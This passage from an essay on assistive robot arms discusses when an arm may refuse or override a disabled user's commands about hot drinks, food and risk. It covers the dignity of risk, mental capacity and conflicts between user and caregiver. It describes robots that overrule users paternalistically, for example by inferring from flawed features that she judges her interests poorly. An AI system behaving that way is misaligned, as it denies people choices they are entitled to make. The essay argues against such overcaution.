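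These participants were supervising an exploration robot and did not depend on it to eat. The learned rule would also need to change for an assistive arm, because it depends partly on how useful the person's help is likely to be. A user who answers slowly or through a noisy input would be rated as less helpful, so the arm might ask her least, even when the decision affects her own meal.

### When the user has the facts wrong

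Researchers have studied refusal less than asking. *When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, but the assistive arm trials described in earlier sections did not include an arm that refuses and explains why.

Nikolaidis and colleagues give everyday examples of mistaken commands. A user may steer the gripper into a grasp that looks secure but will let a bottle slip, or put something heavy on top of something fragile. Their robot, which has a penalty for disagreement, can steer her towards the better option without speech or a display. But she learns only that the arm is heading somewhere else, not whether it has noticed a danger or misread her.

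Telling her the fact is better when there is time, partly because the robot may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a person's values exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact that she knew. For example, the camera may have missed a tray on her lap. If the robot says "I can't see a tray on your lap" instead of "unsafe command", she can check whether it is right. If there is no time for that, the robot can hold the mug over the table first and explain afterwards.

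Some users have said they want this kind of help. One power wheelchair user in the study by Styler and colleagues described their preferred way to learn: "Let me do it, but just show me how to do it."

### The right to take a risk

Once the user has the facts, the robot needs a reason other than her ignorance to refuse a command. Disability advocates have long argued that protection can do harm. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske used the phrase "the dignity of risk" for what overprotected people lose. People without disabilities burn their tongues, eat food their doctors advise against and carry full mugs across carpets without having to justify it. Nanavati and colleagues describe the social model of disability, in which disability comes from a mismatch between a person's abilities and her surroundings. An arm that will pour tea for visitors but not for its owner adds to that mismatch.

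The wheelchair users whom Styler and colleagues interviewed valued their independence highly. One said, "I just prefer to be in control of stuff." But they were talking about who steers the arm, not about danger, and not all of them wanted to handle the risky parts themselves. One suggested that the robot should handle hot drinks more automatically and keep clear of the stove, and a user's right to take risks includes the right to delegate them in this way.

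Caregivers, clinicians and manufacturers, however, have duties to prevent serious harm. A user who lifts a scalding mug with her own hand acts alone, but when a robot arm brings it to her, she relies on the company that designed the arm, the caregiver who boiled the water and perhaps a clinician who prescribed the arm. They may reasonably object to taking part in an injury. This objection can't justify refusing every risky command, because the same people supply powered wheelchairs that users can drive into traffic. It is stronger when the injury would be severe and permanent, and strongest when somebody else is in danger, because the user can accept the risk of a burn for herself but not for a child sitting next to her.

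More data won't necessarily settle a disagreement between a caregiver and a user. Suppose both agree that the mug has a 5% chance of spilling. A caregiver who rates the harm of a spill at 100 and the pleasure of the tea at 2 will refuse, because the expected harm is 5, which outweighs the pleasure. The user rates the harm at 30 and the tea at 4, so her expected harm is only 1.5 and she goes ahead. They disagree about how much the spill and the tea matter, and the user has the better claim to decide that because the tea would spill on her.

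Milli and colleagues' result on missing features shows how a robot could get this wrong while appearing to serve her. If its features include only spills, burns and time, her insistence on managing the mug herself looks like a string of errors, because the features leave out the independence she gains. The robot would then treat her as a poor judge of her own interests and overrule her more often.

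Instead of refusing, the robot can tell her the risk once, ask her to confirm, and then do what she asked in the safest available way, for instance by moving slowly or using a cup with a lid. It should not repeat the warning with every morning's tea, because after the first week she will confirm it without listening.

### When the user's judgement is impaired

The cases so far assume that the user understands the risk, but some people who need a robot arm also have trouble with memory or judgement, for example after a stroke or a brain injury. Someone who has difficulty with decisions in general may still be able to make a particular one. Six of the ten participants in Styler and colleagues' two-hour study reported significant difficulty making decisions, yet they could say which form of control they preferred and why.

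English law draws a similar line. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity is judged for a specific decision at a specific time. A person lacks it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity. In 2014 the UN committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued that states should not use such tests to take away anyone's right to decide, and should instead support people in deciding. Critics reply that another person sometimes has to step in when someone can't grasp, even with support, that the tea is boiling.

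An assistive arm can't determine which of these views is right, and it is poorly equipped to assess anyone's capacity to make decisions. It can measure slow replies, reversed commands and erratic pushes, but a movement disorder can produce all of these in someone whose judgement is sound. If a user does need protection, a person who knows her should assess the specific decision and review it later. A limit on boiling drinks, for example, would still let her choose her own food.

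A user whose judgement varies could also set rules for herself in advance. Someone who gets confused when tired might tell the arm to bring only lukewarm drinks after nine in the evening. If she then asks for hot tea at ten, obeying her would defeat the purpose of the rule, but refusing would put her earlier wishes above her current ones. She should decide beforehand how she can cancel the rule, for example by waiting ten minutes and asking again.

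### When user and caregiver disagree

A caregiver often sets up the arm, and both the caregiver and the user may benefit from it. Tyler Schrenk, a disabled advocate whom Nanavati and colleagues quote, hoped such robots would "decrease the workload on family members" and give disabled people more independence. Nine of Styler and colleagues' ten participants had help from a personal care attendant. Eight said they would rather deal with a person than with technology if both did the job equally well. An arm that damages a user's relationship with her caregiver could therefore harm her more than it helps.

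The interests of the user and the caregiver can still conflict. Suppose a user with diabetes tells the arm to bring a second slice of cake, and her caregiver has told it not to. If his reason is that the cake is bad for her, he is making a judgement about her life, which a capable adult is entitled to reject. He has a stronger case if the arm swings through the space where he works, because he may get hurt. If he objects to cleaning up every spill, that is a fair complaint about his workload, which the two of them can negotiate, perhaps by agreeing on a lidded cup. The arm receives the same instruction, "don't bring it", in each case and cannot tell which reason he has.

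Before any dispute arises, the designer has to decide whose settings prevail. One possibility is to give the user the final say on what she eats, when, and how much risk she takes, and to let the caregiver restrict movements that could hit him. Limiting her own choices would require her agreement or a proper assessment of her capacity to make decisions. The caregiver would still have more power, because he can unplug the arm or leave food out of reach, and a user who depends on him for everything else may not feel free to complain.

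If a caregiver changes a setting to restrict the arm, the screen should at least show the user what changed and who changed it. Otherwise she may mistake a refusal for a fault and keep pushing the joystick, and the software may misclassify her continued pushing as spasms.
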